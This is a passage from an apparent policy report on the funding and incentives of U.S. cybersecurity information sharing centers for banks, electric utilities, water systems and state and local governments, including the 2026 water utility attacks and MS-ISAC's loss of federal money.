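Charging dues does not solve this problem. Suppose each member pays 5:

| What the bank does | Net benefit without dues | Net benefit with dues of 5 |
|---|---|---|
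| Reports, like the other nine | 17 | 12 |
| Keeps quiet but still gets the nine reports | 27 | 22 |
| Keeps quiet and loses its membership | 0 | 0 |

The dues lower the first two figures equally, so a bank still gains 10 by not reporting. Higher dues wouldn't change this, because a member owes them whether or not it reports. Dues can pay for analysts and software, and banks will pay them as long as they expect the center to be worth the price. But the analysts also need reports to work on, and paying dues gives a bank no more reason to write them.

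Excluding banks that withhold reports changes the incentive, since a bank then has to choose between 17 and 0. However, a center with this rule would need at least five banks to start. Without dues, a bank that joins three others receives 9 for a report that costs it 10, so it would do better to stay out. If it joins four others, it receives 12 and gains 2.

The bigger difficulty is that the center usually can't tell whether a silent bank is hiding an attack or hasn't had one. If it expelled every silent member, it would lose many honest banks and encourage others to send worthless reports. The expelled banks would also be easier targets, which would defeat the government's purpose in asking for a center.

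Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn studied this problem more generally in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). In their model, which leaves out competition for customers, each firm chooses how much to spend on security to keep its own costs down. If firms share information, one firm's spending also helps protect another. Sharing lets a firm reach the same level of security for less, so each firm cuts its spending. Overall security can still improve if the shared information more than makes up for the cuts. But without a further incentive, each firm prefers to use the others' information and withhold its own, and firms end up investing too little in security.

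Gal-Or and Ghose added competition in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, two firms sell similar products, and better security attracts customers. The firms decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set prices. Under these assumptions, more sharing makes more investment worthwhile, and vice versa. The benefits of sharing are greater for larger firms and in industries where customers see the products as close substitutes.

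The two models therefore differ on whether sharing leads firms to spend less on security, and much of the difference seems to come from whether security attracts customers. Banks probably fall in between. Their customers care a lot about the safety of their money, but most can't tell which bank has better defenses. Both papers are theoretical, and neither includes data on how the members of an actual center behaved.

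FS-ISAC can't do much to punish banks that don't report, so its more promising approach is to make reporting less burdensome and more useful to the bank that does it. Anonymity, automatic processing and legal protections, including those against antitrust claims, reduce the burden of reporting, and the center's analysis can help the bank understand the attack it suffered. Suppose these measures cut the burden of a report from 10 to 4, and the analysis is worth 5 to the bank that sent it. The bank then gains 1 by reporting, even if it places no value on helping the other nine.

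Personal relationships probably encourage reporting too. If a security chief never shares anything at the monthly meeting, colleagues may be slower to answer when she needs help. The founders wanted to stop relying on friendships because they left some firms out, but this incentive also leaves out firms below tier 3, which do not attend the meeting.

### Large banks and small ones

One objection to this arrangement is that large banks dominate the center while small ones only consume what it produces. The tiers give some support to the claim that large banks dominate, since the largest firms get the most accounts and the best access to meetings, and firms in the bottom four tiers cannot vote for the board.

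The second half is less worrying, because an alert isn't used up when another bank reads it. If an eleventh, very small bank joins the ten in the example and never reports anything, it gains 30 from their ten reports, and the others lose only the expense of serving it. Silence matters more when a bank is large, because a large bank probably sees more attacks and has more staff who can explain them. Large members' reports can also protect small banks indirectly. Johnson told the Senate that many community institutions depend heavily on outside companies for their core systems and online banking. If one of those companies belongs to FS-ISAC and acts on an alert, it may protect many small banks, including some that have never joined.

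When small banks don't report attacks, other members can miss an early warning, because an attacker may try a new method on a small bank first. A bank with one account at the center and few security staff may not recognize the method or have time to report it. Cheap or free membership makes sense partly because it gives these banks a place to send the reports they do have.

Denying small members a vote is harder to justify, because a board elected only by larger firms may neglect what small ones need. For example, the two lowest tiers can't buy the automated feed, even though a bank with few staff might benefit a lot from having its software block hostile addresses automatically. But large banks pay more, and because dues are voluntary, they could leave if a majority of small members voted to shift costs onto them. This risk would be smaller at a center with compulsory funding. FS-ISAC could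 let the lower tiers elect one or two directors of their own without giving them control of the budget.

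## Electricity and water: compulsory charges and voluntary dues

Banks can stop paying dues to FS-ISAC if they think it is a waste of money, but electric utilities must fund their industry's center through a compulsory charge. Water utilities' dues are also voluntary, though few of these utilities have nearly as much money or staff as a bank. Electric and water utilities both use computers to control physical equipment, so comparing their centers might seem a good way to test whether guaranteed funding produces a stronger one.

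### A center inside an enforcement body

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a nonprofit company that writes reliability rules for the power grid in the United States and much of Canada. It can fine American utilities that break them. It also runs the Electricity ISAC (E-ISAC), which dates from 1999, according to NERC's *E-ISAC Celebrates 25 Years of Cyber and Physical Security Leadership and Collaboration* (2024).

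The center predates NERC's power to fine utilities. When NERC, the industry's reliability council, agreed on reporting criteria with the FBI's NIPC around 2000, utilities still followed its standards by choice. In August 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people. Congress responded with a 2005 law that provided for one organization to enforce reliability standards under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC chose NERC in 2006, and the first binding standards took effect in 2007. Utilities that reported trouble to the center were now reporting it to a branch of an organization that could fine them.

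Many of the incidents E-ISAC (2026) asks utilities to report are physical, such as unusual drone flights near facilities, threats against staff, cut wires, arson and gunfire that damages equipment. It also asks for reports of odd behavior in control systems that coincides with a physical break-in, since the two together may indicate a planned attack. NERC runs a large exercise, GridEx, in which utilities and officials practice responding to attacks on the grid. HSToday described steadily growing participation. Utilities can also join CRISP, a program that compares traffic at the edge of their networks with government intelligence.

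### How the assessment works

Each year NERC drafts a budget, takes comments from the industry and submits the result to its board and then to FERC. Once FERC accepts the budget, NERC collects an assessment from the companies that supply electricity to customers, roughly in proportion to how much electricity their areas use. The companies must pay whether or not they read any alerts, and they pass the cost on in their rates.

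NERC's board approved increases of 4.3% in its budget and 4.9% in its assessment for 2026, the American Public Power Association reported. FERC accepted the budget on October 30, 2025, according to WECC, which enforces NERC's standards in the western states.

NERC's draft budget calls for steeper increases, of 10.3% a year from 2027 to 2029. The American Public Power Association's *Comments on 2027 Business Plan and Budget* (2026), written with two other groups of public power companies, put NERC's assessments at $78 million in 2022 and $153 million by 2029, which implies about $114 million in 2026 at the planned rate of increase. Spread over the roughly 4.7 billion megawatt-hours that the United States and Canada use in a year, the 2026 assessment comes to about 25 cents a year for a typical American household. The money pays for all of NERC's work, including writing and enforcing standards,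 so E-ISAC gets only part of it.

The public power groups did not oppose spending more where reliability or security justified it, but they asked NERC to keep yearly increases slightly below 10%, which they thought it could do by rebuilding its reserves more slowly. They also suspected duplication because federal agencies were already investing in threat intelligence and AI security. Most importantly, they asked NERC to define what its major investments should achieve and how it would measure the improvement. RTO Insider's *ERO Budget Nears OK Despite Canada’s Concerns* reports that Canadian utilities had objected in an earlier round, when NERC proposed to raise spending by 13.3% to build up its cybersecurity work.

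These complaints reflect how compulsory funding changes companies' relationship with the organization they fund. A bank can argue with FS-ISAC's leaders in private and leave if that fails, but a power company has to argue through a budget process, much of it in public. Outsiders can therefore learn more about NERC's spending plans than about FS-ISAC's.

### The wall between sharing and enforcement

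Suppose an intruder gets into a power company's network through a former employee's account that NERC's standards required the company to close. Other companies would benefit from knowing how the intruder used the account. But a full report would also give NERC a record of the company's violation.

NERC tries to solve this with a code of conduct. E-ISAC's staff are not allowed to tell NERC's enforcement staff about possible violations, and the staff who monitor compliance are not allowed to ask them. NERC told Utility Dive that it also keeps the two groups of employees apart and has put a firewall between their computer networks.

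These rules protect only the report, so the company can still be fined if an auditor independently finds the same lapse in its list of accounts. That seems right, since otherwise a company could escape any penalty by confessing to E-ISAC first. But a cautious company lawyer may see little reason to create another written record of the incident.

Information can also reach NERC's rule writers. RTO Insider's *NERC Clarifies Information Sharing, APBs in Compliance Filing* described NERC assuring FERC that E-ISAC does not breach utilities' confidentiality when it shares information for developing standards. Standards should be better when they are based on real attacks rather than guesses, but a utility might reasonably worry that what it shares will lead to a new rule it has to pay to follow, even if nobody learns which utility made the report.

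It is unclear whether utilities trust the arrangement. The commission, in a report covered by Utility Dive, called E-ISAC well resourced but found that its place inside NERC may hinder sharing, "an obstacle without an obvious solution." It concluded that the center would probably lose important funding and relationships if it moved out of NERC. NERC's assurances are evidence that the rules exist, but its need to keep repeating them suggests that some doubt remains. The electricity center's good record with NIPC in 2000 doesn't show that utilities trust the arrangement now, because NERC had no power to fine anyone then.

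Congress could solve the funding problem by letting FERC approve an assessment for a separate center. Keeping the relationships with NERC's engineers would be harder. Those engineers know how the grid works and which utilities depend on each other, so an independent center would need to hire people with that knowledge or keep asking NERC for help.

### WaterISAC and its dues

WaterISAC has no parent organization that can fine or tax. The water associations that founded it in 2002 appoint utility managers to its board, and EPA grants helped pay for its early years. It now charges dues, so it is less exposed to a loss of federal money than the center for state and local governments is.

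The prices in WaterISAC's *Membership* depend on how many people a utility serves and whether it handles drinking water, wastewater or both. A selection of the 2026 rates:

| People served | Water or wastewater only | Both |
|---|---|---|
| 3,300 or fewer | $125 | $125 |
| 3,301 to 20,000 | $325 | $650 |
| 20,001 to 49,999 | $650 | $1,300 |
| 100,000 to 199,999 | $2,550 | $3,825 |
| 500,000 to 599,999 | $4,250 | $6,100 |
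| 1.5 million or more | $8,500 | $11,800 |

Small utilities pay WaterISAC little in total but more per customer than large ones. A village system with 300 customers pays $125, or about 42 cents per customer, while a city system with 1.5 million customers pays just over half a cent for each. Most villages probably stay out for reasons other than cost. An operator who also reads the meters and repairs the pipes may never have heard of WaterISAC, or may have no time to read what it sends.

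WaterISAC raised its dues for 2026, the lowest by about 9% and the highest by about 32%. They had previously ranged from $115 to $8,910, according to WaterISAC's *FAQS*. The center said it wanted to sustain its existing services and add others, including more training, "office hours" with analysts and a new platform for sharing threat information. It had to justify the increase to members who could leave, whereas NERC has to persuade its board and FERC.

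In some ways WaterISAC is more open than FS-ISAC. Any number of a member's employees can have accounts at no extra charge, while a bank in FS-ISAC's lowest tier gets one account. Consulting engineers who work for utilities can join, as can people in Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Britain and the Netherlands. So can government agencies responsible for water resources, public health or law enforcement, including some that regulate water utilities. Members must accept terms for handling sensitive information, but a utility with something embarrassing to report may still worry about who will read it.

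### What it means to cover the water sector

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and 91% of them serve fewer than 10,000 people each, according to Water Online's *Hunting Viruses In Your Water System*. Joining WaterISAC would help these roughly 45,500 small systems, but even if all of them became water-only members, their dues would total only $6 million to $15 million a year, and probably near the low end, because most serve 3,300 people or fewer.

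The number of members is a poor guide to how many people a center protects. In a state with 1,000 water systems, ten might serve a million people each and the other 990 a thousand each. If only the ten large systems join, the center covers 1% of the systems and 91% of the people, whereas if only the 990 small ones join, it covers 99% of the systems and 9% of the people. A center can accurately report either percentage, so it can choose the one that looks better.

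Counting people makes more sense if the worry is one attack that cuts off water to a large city, while counting systems is better if attackers look for whatever is easiest to break into. A campaign may then start with small systems, and a center made up of big cities could miss the first signs. A small system's report may also be useful elsewhere, for example if a village finds a vulnerability in a pump controller that a suburb also uses.

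WaterISAC serves 20,000 very small utilities through an arrangement with the National Rural Water Association, according to *WaterISAC reckons with range of threats after summer of cyberattacks* (Starks, 2026). That looks like two fifths of the 50,000 community systems, but the 20,000 may include wastewater utilities, which the 50,000 does not. Service through an association is also weaker than membership. An alert that the association forwards to a town clerk counts as coverage, but it helps only if someone understands it and can change the equipment.

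### The attacks of summer 2026

Cyberattacks have disrupted dozens of water utilities in recent years, forcing them to take systems offline, run equipment by hand or suspend billing, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026). The wave that began in late July 2026 was unusually broad. Attackers targeted more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota in the last week of the month, and by August 10 utilities in at least a dozen states had reported incidents to the FBI, according to Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat*. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Local water utilities are under cyber attack* that the attacks had no known effects on public health.

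CISA warned on July 30 of a "significant escalation" in attacks on programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and treatment equipment. Many controllers were built before anyone expected to connect them to the internet. If a utility or its contractor puts one online so that staff can check it from home, outsiders may also be able to reach it.

Nobody claimed responsibility for the attacks. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) quoted an unnamed expert as saying that intelligence linked the activity to Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. President Trump disputed that Iran was behind the attacks, although CISA had issued alerts pointing to Iran. Tom Dobbins, WaterISAC's executive director, sided with CISA and told Starks that the president "may not have been fully briefed," which an official whose budget came from the White House might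 have found harder to say.

In 2023 attackers took over an internet-connected controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and federal agencies then told utilities to change default passwords and take such devices off the internet. Three years later Dobbins still named exposed equipment and old controllers as the sector's leading weaknesses, so a shortage of warnings does not seem to have been the main problem. He also listed insecure connections through the contractors who install and maintain control systems, employees who open malicious email, and small utilities' trouble with basics such as changing passwords. He said the old equipment survives because it still works, which gives utilities little incentive to replace it.

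WaterISAC responded mainly by trying to share information faster. On September 30 it announced that it would use a threat intelligence platform from Cyware, a company that already works with other industries' ISACs. The platform should help WaterISAC's analysts and make it easier to exchange warnings with other sectors. The attacks may have made this more urgent, but they probably weren't the original reason, because WaterISAC had already promised a sharing platform when it raised its dues for 2026.

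A faster alert will help a city utility whose staff can act on it the same day, but it may help a town much less if the only person who can safely reconfigure the pump controller is a contractor two counties away.

### The Water Watch Center

The Water Watch Center, which opened on August 7, 2026, offers that town something different. The National Rural Water Association, which also works with WaterISAC, founded it with DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer project that grew out of the DEF CON hacking conference. The project started much smaller, matching volunteers with six utilities in Utah, Vermont, Indiana and Oregon in November 2024, according to the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy's *First water utilities take volunteer cyber help* (2024). The volunteers mapped networks, helped with basic security and wrote plans for responding to incidents.

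The new center pays commercial security firms, initially five, to monitor small utilities at no charge to the utilities. The service is meant for those that serve fewer than 10,000 people. If the monitoring finds a problem, the utility can fix it or ask for one of Franklin's volunteers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The organizer Jake Braun said the aim was scale. A monitoring firm can watch many networks at once, while volunteers can visit only a handful of towns.

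By November 20 the center was providing free monitoring and help to utilities in 26 states, according to *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026). *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reported that just over 100 systems had contacted the center. That is about four per state, or roughly 0.2% of the small systems it was set up to serve, and some of them may not be receiving monitoring yet. The center was only three and a half months old, so the low figure reflects the size of the job more than the center's performance.

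Free monitoring is also technically limited because it usually covers only ordinary computers and the traffic between them. An attacker who reaches a pump controller directly over the internet may never touch those computers, so the utility would still need to take the controller offline. The center's consultations may therefore matter as much as its monitoring.

The Water Watch Center mainly defends individual utilities rather than circulating warnings, so it is not really an ISAC, but it could become a good source of warnings. A small water utility with no security staff often can't report an attack because it doesn't know it has had one. If a monitoring firm sees the same intrusion at five utilities, it could tell WaterISAC, which could warn the others. That would depend on the utilities' permission and the firms' willingness to share what they find.

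Meanwhile in Texas, Governor Greg Abbott and the White House's national cyber director started Project Watershed 250, which gives water utilities free cyber defense resources (WaterTech Online, *Texas launches cyber defense for Texas water supply*, 2026). The American Water Works Association's chief executive, David LaFrance, asked Congress to support utilities' "continued cybersecurity investment" (AWWA, 2026).

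### Does the money explain the difference?

The guaranteed income from an assessment lets NERC plan several years ahead, hire analysts without worrying that members will leave, and serve utilities that would never have paid dues. WaterISAC, by contrast, has to keep its prices low enough for members to renew. Guaranteed income alone does not show that electricity has the stronger center.

But by early 2001, when NERC could not yet compel anyone to pay, the electricity center was already ahead of the banks' and telecommunications centers in exchanging reports with NIPC. Something other than compulsory charges must have helped, and the industry's long experience of cooperating to keep the grid running is a likely reason. A serious mistake by one power company may also put out its neighbors' lights, while a water system that fails usually affects only its own customers.

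Regulation is another explanation. NERC's standards require the larger power companies to employ people who understand cybersecurity and can read an alert and act on it. Water has no comparable federal rules. A 2018 law requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and prepare emergency plans, but most systems are smaller than that. In 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Several states sued, with support from the American Water Works Association and the National Rural Water Association, and the EPA withdrew the requirement that October.

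Size and wealth also matter. The country has about 3,000 electric utilities and many times more water systems. Geller said rural water utilities are severely short of money, usually have no security expert, and depend on aging, insecure equipment. Giving WaterISAC a budget as large as NERC's would not directly change these conditions, but the center could spend some of the money on people who visit small utilities.

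A fairer test would compare the electric and water utilities in towns that run both. Such a town already pays for E-ISAC through its assessment, but can choose whether to spend a few hundred dollars on WaterISAC. If its electric staff used E-ISAC much more than its water staff used WaterISAC, the town's size and wealth could not explain the gap. Regulation still might explain it, so the best towns to study would be those whose electric utilities are too small for most of NERC's standards to apply.

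So far, the comparison suggests that secure funding probably makes a center bigger and steadier, and it solves the problem of companies that benefit without paying. It doesn't give members staff who can use the warnings, which seems to be what water utilities lack most. Like the banks' dues, an assessment also gives members no extra reason to report an attack.

### Is a center with compulsory charges still voluntary?

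NERC's *Statement on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* calls E-ISAC "a private entity." That is accurate about its ownership, but private organizations do not usually have a federal agency approving a charge on everyone in their industry. Clinton's 1998 directive preferred voluntary participation and asked officials to avoid unfunded mandates. This charge is a funded mandate, created by Congress rather than the White House.

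Even a utility that has to pay for a center can decide whether its staff sign up for the portal and, usually, whether to follow the advice in an alert. Most sharing is voluntary too, but a NERC standard, CIP-008, requires the utilities it covers to report certain cyber incidents to both E-ISAC and the federal government. They must report a serious incident within an hour of determining that it has occurred. When NERC advised CISA on a planned federal reporting rule, it cited its experience of enforcing mandatory reporting and of running E-ISAC.

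The law requires electric utilities to send E-ISAC some reports, and they choose to send others. The mandatory reports give E-ISAC a minimum amount of information, whereas no bank or water utility has to report to its center. But the requirement covers only incidents that meet the standard's definition. E-ISAC will learn of an odd login that turned out to be harmless, or a drone that circled a substation twice, only if someone at the utility thinks it is worth reporting.

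The compulsory charge is easier to defend than compulsory sharing would be. Everyone on the grid benefits when one company avoids a blackout, so it is reasonable for everyone to contribute, and 25 cents a household for all of NERC's work is a small amount. The main drawback is that utilities cannot leave, which is the simplest way for members to tell a center that it is not useful. FERC's review and the public comments put some of the same pressure on the center, and they would put more on it if NERC published the kind of results that the public power groups asked for. Without those results, regulators reviewing the center's costs cannot see what it prevents.

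The water sector could adopt a similar model. Community water systems serve roughly 300 million people, so an annual charge of five cents per person would raise about $15 million. A 2024 bill in Congress, supported by the American Water Works Association, proposed an industry-led body under the EPA to write cybersecurity requirements for water systems, much as NERC does for electricity. If Congress returns to the idea, it will have to decide whether to put WaterISAC inside that body. Keeping it separate, with its own share of the charge, would avoid asking small utilities to admit their mistakes to the organization that writes their rules.

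## The state and local governments' center and the loss of federal money

Electric utilities have to fund their center, and water utilities can choose whether to fund theirs. For about two decades, federal money let state and local governments use their center, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), for free. The federal government withdrew that money in 2025, and the center began charging dues. By June 2026, it had lost about 70% of its members.

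### A state official's idea

William Pelgrin, then New York's chief security officer, set up the center in late 2002 with a small group of northeastern states, and all 50 states eventually joined. Federal support began in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). In 2010 the center became part of the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit known for its free guides to configuring software safely. CIS, which runs the center, is easily confused with CISA, the federal agency that paid for it.

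MS-ISAC is a division of the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit, so its members do not own it. CIS promises in its *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* to work with MS-ISAC's executive committee on new prices if federal money returns. State agencies, local governments, tribes and territories can join, and so can public schools, hospitals and utilities. A town's water utility can therefore belong to both MS-ISAC and WaterISAC.

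The center sends out alerts, as other ISACs do, but some of its services also help defend members' networks directly. Its Albert sensors compare the traffic on a government's network with patterns from known attacks, and CIS analysts watch the results around the clock. Another service blocks employees' computers from reaching web addresses known to be malicious, which gives some protection even to employees who never read an alert. Members could also get help responding to an attack.

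### What the government paid

Congress appropriated the money, and CISA passed it on through a cooperative agreement, a kind of grant in which the agency stays involved in the work. Accounts of the amount differ. StateScoop's *MS-ISAC loses federal support for threat intelligence, incident response* (2025) reported CISA's statement that the $10 million it cut in March 2025 was "less than half" of what it gave CIS, which puts the total above $20 million a year. StateScoop's *Sen. Mark Warner to introduce bill to restore MS-ISAC funding* (2026) described a proposed $50 million as double the earlier federal investment, which implies about $25 million, or roughly $1,350 for each of the center's 18,574 members.

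The money stopped in stages:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | DHS ended support for a related center for election offices, which CIS also ran |
| March 6 | CISA stopped funding ten categories of MS-ISAC's work, including threat analysis, incident response and training |
| June 23 | CIS introduced paid membership |
| By early August | DHS barred governments from spending federal cybersecurity grants on membership |
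| September 30 | The cooperative agreement expired, and the remaining federal money ended |

CIS itself paid for the defunded work in the meantime. In the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026), Carlos Kizzee, a senior vice president at CIS, put the cost at about $1 million a month.

State officials had little reason to expect the March cut. In February a DHS spokesperson had said that support for MS-ISAC would continue. On March 7, the day after CISA stopped the funding, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem wrote to the states' chief election officials to encourage them to use MS-ISAC's services.

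### Was the work redundant?

CISA told StateScoop it made the March cut to save about $10 million a year, focus the agency on critical work and "eliminate redundancies." In September CISA described the agreement's expiry as its "planned end" and part of a new model, under which CISA would help governments directly through grants, free tools and regional advisers. The tools included scans for weaknesses and tests of whether employees fall for fake emails.

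Some of this overlaps with what MS-ISAC offered, but CISA told governments with Albert sensors in its announcement to keep dealing with CIS for that service. The direct help also included a call for security teams every two months, which does not replace analysts who watch a network overnight. CISA also had fewer people to provide the help. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) wrote in a letter to governors that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce since January 2025.

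CIS replied that the cuts would leave state and local governments vulnerable to foreign attackers. It also maintains, in *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, that most of the threat intelligence CISA sent to these governments came from MS-ISAC's data. If so, CISA was cutting funding for one of its own sources. CIS has an interest in that claim, but state technology officials also defended the center. Minnesota's chief information officer, Tarek Tomes, said it was especially important for small local and tribal governments.

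A survey of members found more lopsided support. According to the Washington Examiner's *Washington limits states’ access to critical cyber resources*, 95% said their cybersecurity would suffer without the center's services, and 83% said alternatives would be hard to find. But people who get a service for free have little reason to say they could do without it. Members' decisions once they had to pay are better evidence, though their budgets also affected those decisions.

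### The elections center

The Elections Infrastructure ISAC served state and local election offices and the companies that supply their equipment. Before the 2024 election, the center and CISA warned officials about envelopes of white powder sent to election offices in at least 15 states, according to the Brennan Center.

In a letter to Representative Joseph Morelle dated March 4, CISA (2025) said that the center's federally funded work "no longer effectuates Department priorities." The agency was reviewing its election security work, focusing particularly on false information, but it did not accuse the elections center of anything specific in the letter. CISA added that CIS could still run the center with other money.

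StateScoop reported that many states bar election offices from accepting help from any group that lacks a cooperative agreement with the federal government. Ending the center's agreement therefore removed its budget and also its legal permission to help election offices in those states.

CIS at first announced that it no longer supported the elections center, but some of the work continued. During Maine's statewide referendum in 2025, the center sent updated reports every two hours, Governing reported. Maine's secretary of state, Shenna Bellows, said it was the first time the state could not join a nationwide online situation room, where officials could share information as problems arose. Election offices that want to keep their benefits now have to buy MS-ISAC membership.

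### The price of staying

Membership for a single organization costs up to $1,495 a year if its annual budget is under $25 million and $29,995 if its budget is over $1 billion, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services*. A state can also buy a membership that covers all its eligible public bodies, for $175,000 if it has fewer than a million people and $850,000 if it has 15 to 25 million. A state of 650,000, about the size of Vermont, would pay 27 cents per resident, while a state of 20 million would pay about 4 cents.

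The lowest band for single organizations is very wide. A village with a budget of $500,000 pays 0.3% of it, while a town with $24 million pays 0.006%. WaterISAC charges its smallest utilities $125, though it offers a narrower service. CIS waives the first year's dues for organizations in the lowest band that say they can't afford them.

When CIS set the new terms, it kept a few things free for everyone, including a feed of indicators from public sources or that members no longer see in active use. It said nonmembers would get edited versions of its analysts' reports about two weeks after members did. Many of the warnings may be out of date by then.

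CIS later added a free program, MS-ISAC Connect. In February 2026 Kizzee told a meeting of county officials that the program would offer events, contact with other governments, and any data the center produces, though he was still working out the details. If nonmembers get all the data, dues will mainly buy monitoring and hands-on help, and a town that only wants warnings will have less reason to pay.

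### Who left

By June 2026 the center had 5,618 members, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They included 21 states, two territories and about 2,700 local bodies with their own memberships. Another 2,895 organizations had joined through 15 statewide memberships. All 56 states and territories were members on the day the federal money ended.

The states that left gave different reasons. Washington State had a budget deficit, and its departure affected nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky reviewed its security programs and decided that membership "did not represent an effective return on investment." Connecticut found the money but was not sure it could continue. Vermont paid for the membership of its towns, schools and utilities, partly because many of them have no technology staff (State of Vermont, 2026).

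CIS president John Gilligan called it a "huge success" to have kept almost half of the states at such short notice. CIS had to cut staff, and new members now get a self-guided tour of the website instead of a welcome session with a person. Thousands of local governments had neither paid nor canceled, and CIS had begun to remove them, starting with those that used few of its services.

CIS also reports that paid memberships now cover close to 28,000 organizations. That figure counts organizations eligible to use a membership, many of which have never signed up, so it is not comparable with the old peak of about 19,000, which counted organizations that had joined.

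CIS had hoped that more states would budget for dues when their fiscal years began on July 1. By November, 16 states had statewide memberships, only one more than in June.

### New pressure from AI

Two Democratic senators cited the threat of AI-assisted hacking in arguing for the money to be restored. In a letter of May 7, 2026, one of them, Senate Democratic leader Charles Schumer, pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software flaws (Senate Democrats 2026). He asked DHS for a plan by July 1 and wanted to know, among other things, how the department would tell state and local governments about newly found flaws in real time, get fixes to the right people and help install them before attackers struck. He noted that DHS had designated MS-ISAC in 2010 as these governments' main source of monitoring and threat intelligence, and he accused the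 department of suspending funding that Congress had mandated.

Schumer was right that an existing network could spread such warnings faster than a new one, but a free alert does not give a town the staff to install the fixes. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 80% of local governments had fewer than five employees dedicated to security.

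In June, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the *Guaranteeing Universal Access to Cybersecurity Act* (2026). It would provide $50 million a year, require free membership for any state or local body that applies, and have CISA and the center try to win back those that left. The center would also have to report every year on its membership, its intelligence work, major incidents and how well it reached governments with few resources. Congress would learn more than before, but still not whether members suffered less damage than nonmembers. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

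On September 3 the Center for Internet Security (CIS, 2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI in which state and local governments and infrastructure operators will use the company's technology to find, confirm, prioritize and fix weaknesses in their systems. Participants will vary in size and skill. CIS promised to publish guidance and lessons from the pilot, but did not say how many organizations would take part or how it would judge success.

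The pilot addresses the staff shortage more directly than another stream of alerts would. If the software can sort a hundred possible flaws and explain how to fix the three most dangerous, one overworked employee might fix them. But if it mostly finds more flaws, it will only add to that employee's work. The pilot is therefore best judged by how many serious flaws participants fix, compared with similar governments that did not get the tools. CIS also did not say who would pay for the tools after the pilot, and small governments have just seen the effects of losing federal money.

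### What the drop in membership means

Kentucky weighed the costs and benefits and may have valued the center at less than its price. But many other governments had already passed their budgets when the bill arrived, and for a time they could not use federal grants to pay it.

Price also can't explain all of the losses, because many local governments could have stayed for free. States with statewide memberships contain about 38% of the US population. If they also had 38% of the old members, about 7,000 organizations were eligible, but only 2,895 had signed up by June. In the rest of the country, about 2,700 local bodies bought their own memberships, compared with roughly 11,500 old members. By this estimate, the center kept about 41% of its members where the state paid and 23% where it did not. These percentages are very rough, because old members may not have been spread evenly by population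 and some states joined late. Still, they suggest that free membership helps a lot and that many governments drop out anyway if they have to sign up again.

Use of the hardship waiver supports the same conclusion. By June only 254 of the 1,592 members in the lowest band were getting free or discounted membership, though thousands of small governments had left. Some may have seen no point in joining for a year if they could not afford the next one. Others probably never heard of the offer, or had nobody with time to fill out the form.

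The old membership count probably overstated how much governments used the center. CIS says its automated feeds of indicators had grown to over 7,500 subscribers, which is well under half the former membership. When a town that never opened its alerts leaves the center, little harm is done, though the town may still have relied on the center for help after an attack.

These figures don't show whether the governments that left suffered more attacks. The attacks that targeted Minnesota's municipal water systems in summer 2026 don't show this either. Although the state was paying for membership only for its state agencies in February, the same wave of attacks reached many other states, and membership would not have taken an exposed pump controller offline.

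### Dependence or a public good?

One criticism of the old arrangement is that it made members dependent on federal money. They never had to budget for the center or decide whether it was worth the money, and the center never had to persuade them that it was. The Treasury meant its 2003 help for the banks' center to be temporary, but the federal government paid for MS-ISAC for two decades without preparing members to take over, so it is not surprising that many were unready.

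The center's intelligence work depended less on federal money than its membership did. CIS says that since mid-2021 the number of federally funded Albert sensors has stayed at about 200, while the number bought by members has grown by 68%. Federal sources that the center dropped or restricted in 2024 had supplied over 35% of its incoming data, but less than 2% of that material was both new and shareable. By June 2026 the center was still collecting data from about 400,000 computers and other devices, with only slight declines as members left. CIS said the loss of federal money had done little harm to its intelligence. It was trying to sell memberships at the time, but the sensor numbers make the claim believable.

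They also suggest that the governments that left had contributed little data. Their departure can still be a loss, because one more town, like one more small bank, adds little to a center's costs, and a town's security also protects people who pay it no taxes, such as patients from the next county who use its hospital. Suppose membership is worth $900 a year to a small town and another $1,000 to its neighbors. At a fee of $1,495, the town will not join, even though the total benefit is $1,900. If serving the town costs the center $300, its absence causes a net loss of $1,600 a year.

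Charging small governments does not raise much money either. If all 1,592 members in the lowest band paid full price, they would bring in about $2.4 million a year, roughly a tenth of the old federal support.

The public-good argument is therefore strongest for small governments. The worry about dependence makes more sense for states and big cities, which have the staff to judge the service and the budgets to buy it. Congress could pay for small governments and let the large ones decide for themselves. Covering the $1,495 for 10,000 small governments would cost about $15 million a year, less than the old agreement and much less than Warner's bill. Because the small governments that most need help are often the least likely to apply, Congress would also need to make enrollment nearly automatic.

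Federal cybersecurity grants could already do some of this. DHS's ban on using them for MS-ISAC dues no longer applies, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. A government that can spend a grant on MS-ISAC or on something else has the money to join and a reason to ask whether membership is worth it. But Congress must renew the grant program, and in November 2026 technology officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing it to do so, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

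## The National Council of ISACs: coordination without authority

The centers for banks, electricity, water and state governments belong to the National Council of ISACs. Members use the council to warn each other about threats that could spread from one industry to another. Clinton's 1998 directive proposed a single center, but each sector ended up with its own, and the council partly makes up for the lack of a shared one. Membership is voluntary, and the council has no authority over the centers that join.

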